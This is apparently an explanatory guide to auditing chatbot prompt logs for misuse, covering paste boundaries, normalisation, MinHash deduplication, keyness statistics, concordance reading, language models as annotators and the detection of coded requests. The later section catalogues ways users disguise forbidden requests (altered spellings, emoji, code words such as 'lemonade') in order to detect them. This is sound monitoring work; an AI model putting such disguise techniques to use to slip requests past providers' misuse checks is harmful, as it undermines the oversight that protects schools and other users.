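The context needs its own word counts because it may contain the evidence. "Make this sound more official" is an innocent request if the pasted text is a job application, but not if it is a fake letter from a bank. Language models that describe users can also confuse the request with the context. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, human annotators doubted or rejected 1,225 traits a model had inferred about users. In 16.1% of these cases, the model had taken the trait from either the subject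 of the task, a fictional framing, or text the chatbot had added to the conversation.

Most logs do not record where a paste begins and ends. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, tested how well 20 models infer the boundary. They asked each model to edit a pasted text, with an unrelated comment typed on the line below. Each model worked the comment into the edited text in between 7.7% and 66.7% of examples. A blank line before the comment did not significantly help any model, but explicit markers around the paste helped 19 of them.

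A model that labels prompts has to estimate the same boundary, although its error rate could be different. If a pupil pastes an essay and types "the teacher must not notice" underneath, a labelling error could mark the most revealing sentence in the prompt as context.

Computer code has the same problem, and its variable names and commands also dominate a frequency list, so it belongs in a separate corpus. Code comments, the notes that programmers write for human readers, should be examined separately. Panthi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 merged a casual remark into the code above it in 81% of cases when the remark was written as a code comment, but never when it wasn't.

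Providers could record where pasted text begins and ends. Panthi and colleagues note that, since September 2026, one interface to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has marked pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks. If the provider stores these marks, an auditor can rely less on guesswork to identify pasted text.

Some studies avoid the problem by shortening long messages. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* cut messages of 5,000 characters or more to their first and last 2,500 characters before classifying them. This usually preserves enough to recognise the task, but it loses a request typed between two long pastes.

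### Spelling

Normalising means replacing variants of a word with one standard form, so that "Volcano" and "volcano" count as the same word. To match conversations against a list of health terms, Wang and colleagues ignored capitals and replaced everything except letters and digits with spaces. Here is what that would do to four prompts from pupils who know that teachers search the log for "quizghost":

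| Typed | After normalising |
|---|---|
| set up QuizGhost | set up quizghost |
| set up q.u.i.z.g.h.o.s.t | set up q u i z g h o s t |
| set up quizgh0st | set up quizgh0st |
| set up 👻 | set up |

The first result is useful. In the second, a rare and suspicious string has become nine single letters, and in the fourth the name is missing. The third survives, but a spelling corrector might change it to "quizghost". That would make the total more accurate, but the auditor would no longer know that somebody had disguised the word, and the disguise is better evidence of intent than the word itself.

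Wang and colleagues kept the original text for their other measurements, and an auditor should do the same. The auditor can then easily compare the original with the normalised text and list every typed form of each word. A word that suddenly appears in five new spellings is worth checking, whichever kind of disguise they use.

### Near-duplicates and templates

Two prompts are near-duplicates if they share most of their wording. A common test breaks each prompt into overlapping sequences of words and compares the two sets. Take "write a poem about my cat" and "write a poem about my dog", in sequences of three words:

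| Sequence | Cat prompt | Dog prompt |
|---|---|---|
| write a poem | yes | yes |
| a poem about | yes | yes |
| poem about my | yes | yes |
| about my cat | yes | no |
| about my dog | no | yes |

The Jaccard measure divides the number of shared sequences by the number of distinct sequences in the two prompts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 3/5 = 0.6

The score depends heavily on the prompt's length and on where the change falls. "Write a song about my cat" also differs from the first prompt by one word, but the two share only one of seven sequences, so they score 0.14. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word prompt would give a score of 0.99. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, counts two pages as duplicates if they score 0.80 or higher. None of the poem prompts would reach that threshold, so short prompts need a lower threshold or a different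 rule.

A million prompts form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare in full. *SomaliWeb v1* uses a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns every word sequence into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard score. The program repeats this with 64 functions, groups the results into 16 bands of four, and fully compares only pairs that match on all four numbers in at least one band. For a pair with score s, the chance of a full comparison is 1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶, which is over 99.9% at 0.8 and about 2.5% at 0.2.

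Filters of this kind remove much of WildChat. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used MinHash to reduce about 990,000 conversations to 520,000. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) counted seven-word sequences in first prompts, found one template in 81,196 conversations, and kept 384,336 after removing near-duplicates. A seven-word filter in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reduced the English part of WildChat-4.8M from 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830. The copies were of no use in these studies because training or testing the models required varied conversations.

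An auditor does. Besides inflating word counts, a template that arrives from many accounts may show that the accounts are working together, and Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated accounts by their similar prompts. The solution is to leave one copy in the corpus for counting and enter the template in a register. At the school, the register might look like this:

| Template | Copies | Accounts | Period |
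|---|---|---|---|
| summarise this article in two sentences (same article) | 25 | 25 | one evening |
| fresh lemonade about …, … words | 40 | 31 | nine days |
| translate … into French | 900 | 1 | one night |

An auditor should read the lemonade template first, because it has spread from pupil to pupil over nine days, with a new topic each time. The translation template has by far the most copies, but it is probably one pupil's script, and the summaries are homework.

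The rule for finding templates has to suit the purpose. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* looked for 120-character stretches repeated within one user's messages, usually in at least eight of them, and removed 5,777 scripted accounts. This would catch the translation script but not 31 pupils who each sent the lemonade template once or twice. The 500-character rule in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* works across accounts, but it needs a much longer shared opening than the lemonade prompts have, and the paper acknowledges that it probably misses other automated use. The Jaccard measure also fails, since "fresh lemonade about volcanoes, 300 words" and "fresh lemonade about the water cycle, 200 words" share only one of nine three-word sequences. A list of the most frequent three-word sequences, with the number of accounts that used each, would reveal "fresh lemonade about" immediately.

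The register should also keep the identifiers of all the prompts behind each template. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a test of web page generation that draws partly on production logs, lists opaque duplicate removal as a recurring fault of such collections because nobody can check afterwards whether items were merged by accident.

### Personal details

Auditors remove names, addresses and numbers to protect users. The Bing Copilot logs used in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* went through automatic filters for phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and similar details before the researchers received them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used Microsoft's Presidio software to find identifiers and replaced them with fake ones.

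Deleting personal details or replacing them with random fakes can destroy evidence. If fifty accounts ask for messages that all give the same phone number, the number links the accounts. Deleting it, or inventing a different fake for each prompt, removes that link. Random fakes also make identical templates look different and add invented names to the frequency list. A consistent label avoids these problems. If "PHONE-17" replaces one number wherever it occurs, the auditor can see the link without seeing the number. However, consistent labels weaken privacy, since anyone who works out who PHONE-17 is can follow that person through the log.

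Name detectors can also remove code words. If the pupils had called an essay an "Emma" instead of a "fresh lemonade", the software would probably have replaced the word as a personal name. Analysts can reduce this loss by detecting duplicates and listing new words in a restricted environment before they run the name detector.

### Exclusions that remove the misuse

Many studies finish by dropping whole users or conversations. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* removed users with fewer than ten sessions. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* required at least three conversations and more than fifteen messages, which left 16,573 of 92,557 users. It then excluded those who seemed to treat the model mainly as a programming interface or a jailbreak target. Both studies needed long, ordinary histories, so both would exclude someone who opens a new account for each forbidden request.

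*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* measured how often a chatbot fails without the user giving any sign of it, and its exclusions suit that question well. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the 100,000 sampled conversations and found a failure in 63% of them, and 79% of those failures were invisible in this sense. The sample left out immediate refusals, which contain no real exchange in which to look for such a failure, and jailbreaks, where it is unclear whether refusing counts as failing. It also left out conversations tagged as explicit. These exclusions made the result easier to interpret.

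In a misuse audit, these exclusions would remove more than the misuse that somebody has already labelled. A refusal is often the first trace of an attempt, and a successful code produces the kind of ambiguous request that the study also dropped. Without information about the pupils' agreement, a classifier would probably label "fresh lemonade about volcanoes, 300 words" unclassifiable. An auditor looking for new misuse could reasonably begin with the conversations that this study excluded.

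## Finding unusual words and reading them in context

Once the text is prepared, software can compare it with other text and, within seconds, list the words that have become unusually frequent. Most of the auditor's work is discarding words that became more common for uninteresting reasons and reading the rest in context.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose the homework chatbot has spread to every school in a region, where 10,000 pupils send it about 2 million words a week. Quizghost, the program that fills in online tests, is no longer new. Pupils typed its name 120 times this week and 200 times in the 10 million words they wrote over the previous five weeks.

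| | This week (target) | Previous five weeks (reference) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "quizghost" | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| All other words | 1,999,880 | 9,999,800 | 11,999,680 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 12,000,000 |

Log-likelihood, the usual keyness statistic, measures how strongly these counts contradict the assumption that the word is equally common in both corpora. This week's text makes up a sixth of all the words, so under that assumption it should contain a sixth of the 320 occurrences, or about 53.3. The other 266.7 should fall in the earlier weeks. Rayson and Potts, in *Analysing keyword lists*, give the formula, in which O stands for an observed count and E for an expected one:

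LL = 2 × (O₁ ln(O₁/E₁) + O₂ ln(O₂/E₂))

LL = 2 × (120 ln(120/53.3) + 200 ln(200/266.7)) ≈ 79.6

*A new approach to (key) keywords analysis* (Gries, 2021) also includes the two cells for all other words, which changes the result here by less than 0.01.

If a word's true rate is the same in both corpora, its score will exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time and 15.13 about 0.01% of the time. A score of 79.6 is therefore strong evidence that the rate changed, but it doesn't show by how much.

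Log ratio measures the size. "Quizghost" occurs 60 times per million words this week and occurred 20 times per million before, so it is three times as frequent. Log ratio is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio:

log₂(60/20) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58

*Log Ratio*, an introduction from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University, explains that a word equally common in both corpora scores 0 and that each extra point represents a doubling. A score of 3 therefore means the word is eight times as frequent in one corpus as in the other.

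### Why significance fails in a large log

Log-likelihood grows with the amount of text. Rayson and Potts imagine a word that occurs 100 times in one 10,000-word corpus and 50 times in another, which gives a log-likelihood of 16.99. If the corpora and the counts are ten times larger, the log-likelihood rises to 169.90, but the log ratio stays at 1.00 because the word is still twice as frequent in the first corpus.

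A commercial provider's log is far larger than that. Suppose one week contains 2 billion words and the reference corpus 10 billion, and "explain" rises from 1,000 to 1,005 occurrences per million. The log-likelihood is about 41.6, well above the strictest critical value given earlier, but the log ratio is 0.007. A public holiday could cause a change that small. Word use always varies a little from week to week, so in a log of this size almost every common word will show a statistically significant difference.

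Statistical significance can be uninformative in much smaller collections too. Rayson and Potts describe a 2006 study by Seale and colleagues, who compared the language of men with prostate cancer and women with breast cancer, using interviews and 12,757 posts from online support groups. Every keyword on the study's list had a p-value below 0.00000001, so the p-values were no help in identifying which differences mattered most.

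Ranking by log ratio alone causes the opposite problem. Evert notes in *Measuring Keyness* that log-likelihood favours very frequent words, while log ratio favours very rare ones. Log ratio is also undefined for a word that never occurs in the reference corpus, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. One common fix is to count such a word as occurring 0.5 times there. A misspelling that pupils typed twice this week and never before would then have a log ratio of 4.3 and rank far above "quizghost". Analysts therefore often use log-likelihood to discard words with too little evidence, then rank the remaining words by log ratio.

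### Testing thousands of words at once

Keyword software tests every word in the corpus, which typically means many thousands of significance tests (McEnery and Hardie, 2012). Suppose this week's text contains 100,000 different words and nothing has really changed. With a threshold of 0.1%, about 100 words will still pass by chance, and the auditor will have to investigate these false trends.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For an overall error rate of 5%, each of the 100,000 words is tested at a threshold of 0.0000005. This raises the critical value to about 25, and the score for "quizghost" is still well above that.

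Evert builds this correction into a conservative version of log ratio. A word's score is the end of its corrected confidence interval that is closest to zero, or 0 if the interval includes zero. For "quizghost" the score is about 0.7, so the word is probably at least 1.6 times as frequent as before, even allowing for the 100,000 tests.

This caution makes the method slow to detect new words. Suppose six pupils ask about "markmole", a rival program that nobody had mentioned before. Its log-likelihood is 21.5, below the corrected threshold, and Evert's score is 0. With corpora of these sizes, a new word needs nine occurrences to score above 0. The auditor would want to know that six pupils had asked about a new cheating program, and should therefore keep a separate list of new words that appear in prompts from two or more accounts. Most will be typing errors and film titles, but a person can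 skim a few hundred quickly.

The correction also doesn't address the assumption that occurrences of a word are independent of each other. Rayson and Potts review several criticisms of this assumption, which is false for conversations. A pupil who types "quizghost" once is likely to type it again a minute later, but the formula counts both uses as separate evidence.

### One user or many

Gries's DP, short for deviation of proportions, measures how unevenly a word is spread. The analyst divides the corpus into parts and calculates two shares for each part. The expected share is the part's share of all the words in the corpus, and the observed share is its share of the word's occurrences. DP is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

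DP = ½ Σ |observed share − expected share|

Suppose the week's log is divided into ten groups of 1,000 pupils and each group wrote the same amount, so the expected share is 0.1 for each group. If 110 of the 120 occurrences of "quizghost" come from one group and the other ten are spread evenly over the remaining nine, the first group's observed share is 110/120, or 0.917, and each of the others has a share of about 0.009.

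DP = ½ × (|0.917 − 0.1| + 9 × |0.009 − 0.1|) ≈ 0.82

DP is 0 for a perfectly even spread and approaches 1 when a small part of the corpus contains all the occurrences. A value of 0.82 means that 82% of the occurrences, or 98 of the 120, would have to move to other groups to make the spread even.

The "trend" may therefore come from a single pupil, or from a single school where quizghost has caught on. Some keyword studies automatically discard words that occur in too few texts, but an auditor who did this could miss the earliest signs of a problem, because new misuse can begin at a single school. A high DP is better treated as a reason to check the account field.

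DP is less useful when each pupil is a separate part. The 120 occurrences can come from at most 120 of the 10,000 pupils, so if everyone writes the same amount, DP will be at least 0.988 however widely the word has spread. Counting the pupils who used the word is simpler and more informative.

An auditor can calculate keyness from the same count. Egbert and Biber proposed in 2019 to fill the two-by-two table with the number of texts that contain a word instead of the number of times it occurs, and an auditor can count users in place of texts. Suppose the account field shows that one pupil typed "quizghost" 110 times this week and ten others typed it once each. The word then has 11 users this week, compared with an average of 20 a week over the previous five weeks. The log ratio is now −0.86 because the number of pupils using the word has fallen by almost half, even though the word has become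 three times as frequent.

Auditors need account identifiers to check whether a few prolific writers produced a keyword. Seale and colleagues had not linked the support-group posts to their writers, so they could not rule this out for some of their keywords. WildChat also has heavy users, who could skew its keywords in the same way.

Evert recommends counting the texts that contain a word, wherever suitable, because two studies independently found that this gives more robust keywords. Gries agrees that dispersion matters but objects to discarding frequency. A count of texts treats somebody who typed a word once the same as somebody who typed it 110 times, and ignores how much each person wrote. The number of texts containing a word also depends heavily on its frequency, which accounted for 91% to 96% of the variation across six widely used corpora, according to *CLLT 'vs' Corpora and IJCL*.

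Gries would report frequency and dispersion separately, since a combined score can hide the difference between two words. In the spoken part of the British National Corpus, "pull" occurs 750 times with a DP of 0.50, and "chairman" occurs 1,939 times with a DP of 0.81. Multiplying each frequency by 1 − DP gives them nearly the same score, 375 and 368. Keeping both figures also helps an auditor notice when one person accounts for most uses of a word. If one pupil asks about quizghost 110 times in a week, the requests don't show a trend, but the pupil may be selling the program to others.

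### Choosing the reference corpus

Keyness measures a difference between two corpora, so a different reference corpus answers a different question.

| Target | Reference | Question | What stays off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| This week's prompts | Last month's prompts | What has become more common? | Misuse that was already common last month |
| The homework chatbot | Another product, such as a reading tutor | What do people want from this product in particular? | Misuse that is equally common in both |
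| Flagged prompts | Unflagged prompts | Which words go with the misuse that the classifier detects? | Misuse that the classifier never detects |

The choice of reference corpus affects which words stand out. Seale and colleagues used the men's and women's texts as each other's reference corpus. The men's keywords included "catheter" and "biopsy", and the women's included "scared" and "husband". This suited a study of gender differences, but words that both groups used equally often could not appear on either list, however important they were to people with cancer. Comparing all the texts with everyday English would have brought many of those words to the top.

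Last month's prompts are the obvious reference for finding new misuse, but comparing against them also picks up seasonal words. In exam season, "revision" and "practice" will fill the top of the list. Using the same week of the previous year removes those words but adds every topic that has entered the syllabus since. Rayson and Potts report a suggestion by Baker to compare more than two sets of texts. A word that stands out against both last month and last year is a better candidate for new misuse than a word that stands out against only one.

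Comparing flagged with unflagged prompts can extend an existing list of suspicious words. If the classifier flags prompts that mention quizghost, and some of those also mention markmole, "markmole" will rank high in the comparison and the auditor can search the whole log for it. The method works even if the classifier misses many cases. Suppose the classifier flags 100,000 words of text and leaves 1.9 million unflagged, and "markmole" occurs 100 times in each. The classifier has missed half the occurrences, but the word is still 19 times as frequent in the flagged text. If the classifier misses every occurrence, the comparison can't find the word, because it never appears in the flagged text.

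### What a keyword list catches and misses

Keyword lists are good for finding new names, tools and set phrases. The analyst finds phrases such as "fresh lemonade about" by running the same calculation on sequences of two or three words.

The method cannot single out events that happen only once. According to Rayson and Potts, about half the different words in a corpus usually occur just once. If the week's log contains 100,000 different words, a name that a pupil types once, in a dangerous request, will be one of about 50,000 words that occur once.

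A misuse can also be common overall but divided among many rare words. If pupils use twelve cheating programs with different names, each name may be too rare to stand out. One solution is to label words by meaning and calculate keyness for the labels. Rayson and Potts describe a study in which Culpeper did this for the characters in *Romeo and Juliet*. Of the 77 words and phrases in the categories that stood out, only five were keywords themselves. However, the software that assigned the labels relied on dictionaries, which would not contain newly invented names, so a person or a language model would first have to recognise all twelve names as cheating programs.

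The most serious gap in searching for unusual words is that it can miss harmful prompts written in ordinary ones. "Write a friendly email asking a customer to confirm their account details" could come from a bank employee or a fraudster. Its wording is ordinary, and the harm depends on who sends the email. Finding ordinary words with hidden meanings, such as "lemonade", calls for methods that compare contexts.

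### Collocation

A keyword list shows that pupils are typing "quizghost" more often, but not what they want to know about it. The words that occur near it give a first indication. Analysts usually count the words within a few places of it on each side. They can use log ratio again to compare a word's frequency near "quizghost" with its frequency in the rest of the text. Laurence Anthony's *common statistics used in corpus linguistics* lists the formula along with several other measures.

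Suppose that collecting the five words on either side of each of the 120 occurrences gives 1,000 nearby words, since some prompts are too short to supply all ten. "Install" occurs 25 times in these 1,000 words and 390 times in the remaining text of about 2 million words.

log ratio = log₂((25 / 1,000) / (390 / 1,998,880)) ≈ log₂ 128 = 7

"Install" is 128 times as frequent near "quizghost" as elsewhere. If "phone" and "answers" also score highly, pupils are probably trying to use the program. High scores for "caught" and "banned" would suggest that they are worried about the consequences. The measure again favours rare words, so a misspelling that occurs only twice, both times beside "quizghost", would score higher than "install". The auditor should require a minimum number of occurrences and users here too, because one pupil could have typed all 25 instances of "install".

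### Reading the lines

Someone then has to read the concordance, if the provider lets anyone read the text. *Reading Concordances* (Dykes, Evert and colleagues, 2025) examined the methods sections of 40 studies from four disciplines to find out how linguists read concordances. An earlier summary of the project, RC21's *Diversity and Innovation in Concordance Organization and Interpretation* (2024), divides what linguists do into selecting, ordering and grouping lines.

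One study took a random sample of 100 lines for each word pair, while another read the first 500 lines that software had chosen as good dictionary examples. A random sample is safer for an audit, since such software is unlikely to choose the strangest requests. The auditor should also take no more than one line from each user. Otherwise, about nine in ten lines in a sample of this week's "quizghost" prompts would come from the same pupil.

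The order of the lines affects what readers notice. In Dykes's *Concordances on paper*, two groups received the same lines from fiction containing the word "cheeks". The group whose lines were sorted by the words after "cheeks" noticed cheeks that flushed or grew paler. The other group, with lines sorted by the words before it, noticed colour rising into cheeks and tears rolling down them. Readers should therefore look at the lines in at least two orders before they settle on categories. RC21's FlexiConc software records each sorting and grouping step so that others can retrace the analysis.

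Next, two readers independently assign each line to a category, using written definitions. Suppose that by summer 2,000 pupils have mentioned quizghost, and the auditor samples one line from each of 100 of them. The readers decide whether each pupil wants to use the program on a test:

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 40 | 10 |
| Reader A: no | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 85 lines, but some of this agreement could be luck. Reader A said yes to 50 lines and reader B to 45. If they had given out the same numbers of yeses at random, they would have agreed on about half the lines. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining, non-random agreement that they achieved:

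κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

By a widely used convention, kappa values between 0.61 and 0.80 count as substantial agreement. Kappa becomes unreliable when almost every line belongs in one category, as will often happen when misuse is rare. Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, had this problem when they checked whether fifteen words on each side gave enough context for a grammatical analysis. They agreed on 294 of 300 lines, but so few lines lacked enough context that kappa was not interpretable, and they reported a version that adjusts for the imbalance.

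Readers may also agree least on the rare cases they are looking for. In Míguez-Rego's *Large language models as first-pass filters for corpus annotation* (2026), three linguists sorted 300 lines containing the Galician word "pobo", which usually means "people", and kept any line in which it might mean "village". The three agreed on 89% of the lines that the majority rejected, but on only 73% of the 37 that the majority kept.

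The two readers at the school discuss their 15 disagreements, looking up the full conversation where a line is unclear, and settle on 47 lines in which the pupil wants to use quizghost on a test. The auditor can now report that about 47% of pupils who mentioned quizghost wanted to use it on a test, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. The figure doesn't cover pupils who use the program without mentioning it to the chatbot. It also depends on how the two readers understood the categories. Gillings and Jaworska (2025), in *How humans and machines identify discourse topics*, found that analysts identified different topics even when they used the same method.

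A sample of 100 lines can easily miss something rare. If none of them contains a particular misuse, up to about 3% of all the lines could still contain it, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a concordance of 50,000 lines, that would be up to about 1,500 cases.

### Language models as readers

Language models could read all 50,000 lines, but an early test went badly. In *Generative AI for corpus approaches to discourse studies* (2024), Curry, Baker and Brookes asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to repeat parts of three published studies. It did reasonably well at sorting 72 keywords from an online forum about diabulimia, an eating disorder in which people with diabetes take too little insulin. But it put "problem" among the emotional words. The original researchers had read the posts and knew that people on the forum used the word as a euphemism for diabulimia. An auditor who gave a model only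 a keyword list would risk the same mistake.

ChatGPT's second task was to read 106 newspaper lines containing the word "homosexuals" and pick out those that linked homosexuality to Islam. A human analyst had found eight. One of the eight never mentioned Islam, but the analyst recognised its description of people being buried alive under walls as a Taliban practice. ChatGPT picked seven lines, misquoting a word in one, and Curry and colleagues judged none of them relevant. When they asked it to try again, it chose five lines, then said that none was directly related to Islam.

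In the third task, ChatGPT had to find the questions in extracts from economics articles. It reported 42. Only 28 of these matched the 47 questions in the original study, and nine were invented or duplicates. Brookes later wrote a blog post titled *Concordance analysis is still something that humans do best* (2024).

Later results are much better. Morin and Marttinen Larsson used GPT-5 to sort 99,406 lines containing forms of the verb "consider". The model first separated judgements, such as "they consider him intelligent", from uses that mean "think about", then sorted the 44,527 judgements by grammatical form. The two tasks took under 60 hours and cost about $104, whereas a person spending ten seconds on each line in each task would need 400 hours.

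The procedure was also far more careful than pasting in lines and asking a question. Morin and Marttinen Larsson wrote long instructions with examples and difficult cases, and tested them on three samples of 100 lines before starting. They sent the model 100 lines at a time, because in batches of 200 its accuracy fell after about the hundredth line. Afterwards, they checked a random sample by hand. To calculate its size, they assumed an accuracy p of 96% and wanted a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence:

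n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.01² = 1.96² × 0.96 × 0.04 / 0.01² ≈ 1,475

A small correction for the size of the corpus reduced this to 1,454 lines. The model was right on 1,440 of them, or 99.0%, and on 99.2% of the sample for the second task. Each decade and type of text contributed lines in proportion to its size, so the check covered the whole corpus. An auditor could sample prompt logs in the same way, by week, language and product.

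It is hard to say how much of the improvement since Curry and colleagues' test comes from better models rather than better instructions. The tasks also differ, because a few words of context usually show the grammar of "consider" but may not show why a pupil asked about quizghost.

Míguez-Rego's task is closer to an audit, because it concerned meaning and the wanted lines were rare. After seeing 100 correctly sorted examples, Claude Opus 4.5 kept all 37 lines that the human majority had kept, plus 11 wrong ones, so a person would need to read 48 lines instead of 300. Without the examples, the model still found all 37 but kept 28 wrong ones. Keeping wrong lines is the right kind of error for a first reader to make, because a person can discard them in seconds but will never see a line that the model has thrown away.

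Perfect recall on 37 lines is limited evidence, because a model that finds only 92% of such lines would have about a 5% chance of finding all 37. Míguez-Rego also refined the instructions until one of the models found more than 95% of the lines that the human majority had kept. Because this tuning used the same human labels as the final test, the result probably overstates the models' performance somewhat. An auditor should write the instructions using one set of lines and test them on another.

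The human labels may also be wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) argues that judging software by its agreement with people was reasonable before large language models, when researchers assumed that people came closer to a text's meaning than any algorithm could. When a model disagrees with two readers about a prompt, the readers may have missed something, so it makes sense to have a third person review the disagreement before counting it as the model's error.

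Language models can also choose what to search for. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* had a model investigate English intensifiers, such as "very" and "really", in 5 million words of books. The model formed hypotheses, ran searches, read the resulting lines and revised the hypotheses without further help. It also closely reproduced the results of two published studies on a different corpus of 40 million words. The system records every search and its result, so a person can repeat any step and check that the model didn't invent a pattern.

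Repeating published studies is easier than finding a new misuse, because the researchers had already decided what to count. The paper also acknowledges that the model brings knowledge from its training to the analysis. An agent that looked only for the kinds of cheating it already knew would have no reason to search for "quizghost", so the auditor should give it the keyword list and the list of new words as starting points.

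## Looking for coded requests

Word counts easily find a new word such as "quizghost" but can miss an old word with a new meaning, such as "lemonade". People also hide meaning in many other ways, and each leaves a different trace.

### How codes hide their meaning

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts codes by the steps a reader takes to recover the meaning, regardless of topic or the writer's motive. Its scheme has eleven classes, divided into 33 narrower types. The table groups the classes by what the code changes and gives examples that pupils might invent for "essay", "homework" or "quizghost".

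| What changes | Class | Invented example | Likely signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string | Orthographic transformation (altered letters) | e55ay | Rare spelling |
| The string | Phonetic substitution (similar sound) | S.A. | Rare spelling |
| The string | Formal compression (shortening) | WME, for "write my essay" | Rare spelling |
| The string | Formal encoding systems (a fixed rule, here the next letter of the alphabet) | fttbz | Rare spelling |
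| The string | Morpho-lexical encoding (new words from old parts) | cheatwork | Rare spelling |
| The script or language | Pictorial and symbolic encoding | quiz👻 | Odd collocation |
| The script or language | Cross-linguistic transformation | Aufsatz, German for "essay" | Odd collocation |
| The meaning | Conventional sign reassignment (a new meaning by agreement) | lemonade | Odd collocation, misfit in embeddings |
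| The meaning | Referential alias encoding (a nickname for one person or thing) | Casper, for quizghost | Odd collocation, misfit in embeddings |
| The meaning | Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | ready meal, for a finished essay | Odd collocation, misfit in embeddings |
| The whole phrase | Semantic circumlocution (roundabout description) | the thing Mr Hill wants by Friday | Repeated phrase, if any |

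Codes that change the string are the easiest to find, because a list of new words will contain most of them. Sound-based codes can be harder to find, because the substitute may be an ordinary word. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), Wan, Li and Huang describe a restaurant review containing the English words "newspaper eat". The Chinese for "not tasty" is "bu hao chi", which sounds like "bao chi" when said quickly, and "bao" can mean newspaper. Only the combination is strange, since both English words are common.

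The same applies to emoji and foreign words. A ghost emoji is normal in October, as is "Aufsatz" in a German lesson, but a ghost emoji directly after "quiz" is worth checking.

When only a word's meaning changes, collocation may show that "lemonade" has started to occur near "300 words", and embeddings offer a second check. The auditor blanks out "lemonade" in every prompt that contains it, because the word would otherwise pull every prompt towards drinks. The auditor then computes an embedding for the rest of each prompt and looks at the nearest other prompts. "Recipe for ___ with two lemons" should lie among recipes, while "fresh ___ about volcanoes, 300 words" should lie among requests for essays.

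Roundabout descriptions are the hardest to find. Every word keeps its usual meaning, and two pupils may describe the same essay differently.

A coded expression can also combine several classes. Firoozfar and colleagues found this in 257 of 1,737 expressions (14.8%). If the pupils replaced "lemonade" with a lemon emoji, an auditor would have to recognise both the picture and the agreed meaning.

### From known terms to unknown ones

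The older way to find codes starts with terms the auditor already knows and looks for words that people use in similar contexts. The simplest version uses Word2vec, a program that learns one embedding per word from the words that occur near it. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two word vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The auditor enters "essay", ranks all other words by their cosine with it, and reads concordances for the highest-ranked words.

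Having one embedding per word is a problem when a code has a common innocent meaning. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first for drinks and the second for schoolwork, so "essay" is (0, 1). If 95% of the uses of "lemonade" in the full log are about the drink, its embedding will be roughly (0.95, 0.05) and its cosine with "essay" only 0.05. In text from a school where the code has caught on, 60% of the uses might mean an essay, which would make the embedding about (0.4, 0.6) and the cosine 0.83. Training a separate model for each school or week can therefore reveal a code that is hard to detect in the full log, although embeddings are less reliable when trained on less text.

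Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, avoided the problem by using a masked language model, which guesses a missing word from the rest of the sentence. They first trained the model further on the forum posts they wanted to search, so that it learned the local usage. The search then has four steps:

1. Collect every sentence that contains a known term, and blank out the term.
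2. Have the model guess each missing word. Keep the sentence only if a known term is among the five likeliest guesses, because a sentence such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about anything.
3. For each word in the model's vocabulary, add up its probabilities over the remaining sentences, and rank the words by their totals.
4. Read the sentences in which the top words occur.

In symbols, the score of a candidate word c is w(c) = Σ h(c, m), where h(c, m) is the probability that the model gives to c in the blanked sentence m. Here is how the third step might look at the school if the known term is "essay":

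| Prompt with "essay" blanked out | report | lemonade | sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| write a ___ about volcanoes, 300 words | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| ___ about the water cycle, 200 words | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Score | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

"Report" ranks first, and a reader will discard it as an ordinary synonym. "Lemonade" ranks second, far above any other food or drink, and its concordance would show whether it is a code word.

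The method beat Word2vec on 1.27 million Reddit posts from forums about drugs and online drug markets. Of its ten highest-ranked words, 50% were on a list of drug slang from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, compared with 10% for Word2vec. For the top 100 words, the figures were 36% and 9%. The true figures are probably higher, because the list was incomplete. Zhu, Gong and colleagues examined ten words that had counted as errors and judged only five to be real ones.

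The researchers could not measure how many codes the method missed. Some terms on the list never occurred in the posts, and others may have occurred only in their ordinary sense.

### Where the search from known terms breaks down

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much coded language such methods miss. It focuses on dog whistles, expressions that seem harmless to the public but carry a second, often hateful, message for insiders. The researchers gave each method a fifth of a collection of known dog whistles and counted how many of the rest it found.

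On seven million tweets, the best Word2vec model found 1.5% of the remaining terms, and 3% of its suggestions were correct. The masked-model method did no better. One of the two models tested also found 1.5% of the terms, but only 0.5% of its suggestions were correct.

These results are far worse than those for drug slang, for several likely reasons. Many dog whistles are phrases, but the masked model can suggest only single words. The drug forums were full of relevant sentences, whereas most of the tweets were about something else. Zhu, Gong and colleagues also got poor results in an early test on hate speech and suggest that the method needs codes with a specific meaning, such as a word for one particular drug. A school's code word for "essay" is specific enough, but a general prompt log resembles the tweets more than the drug forums.

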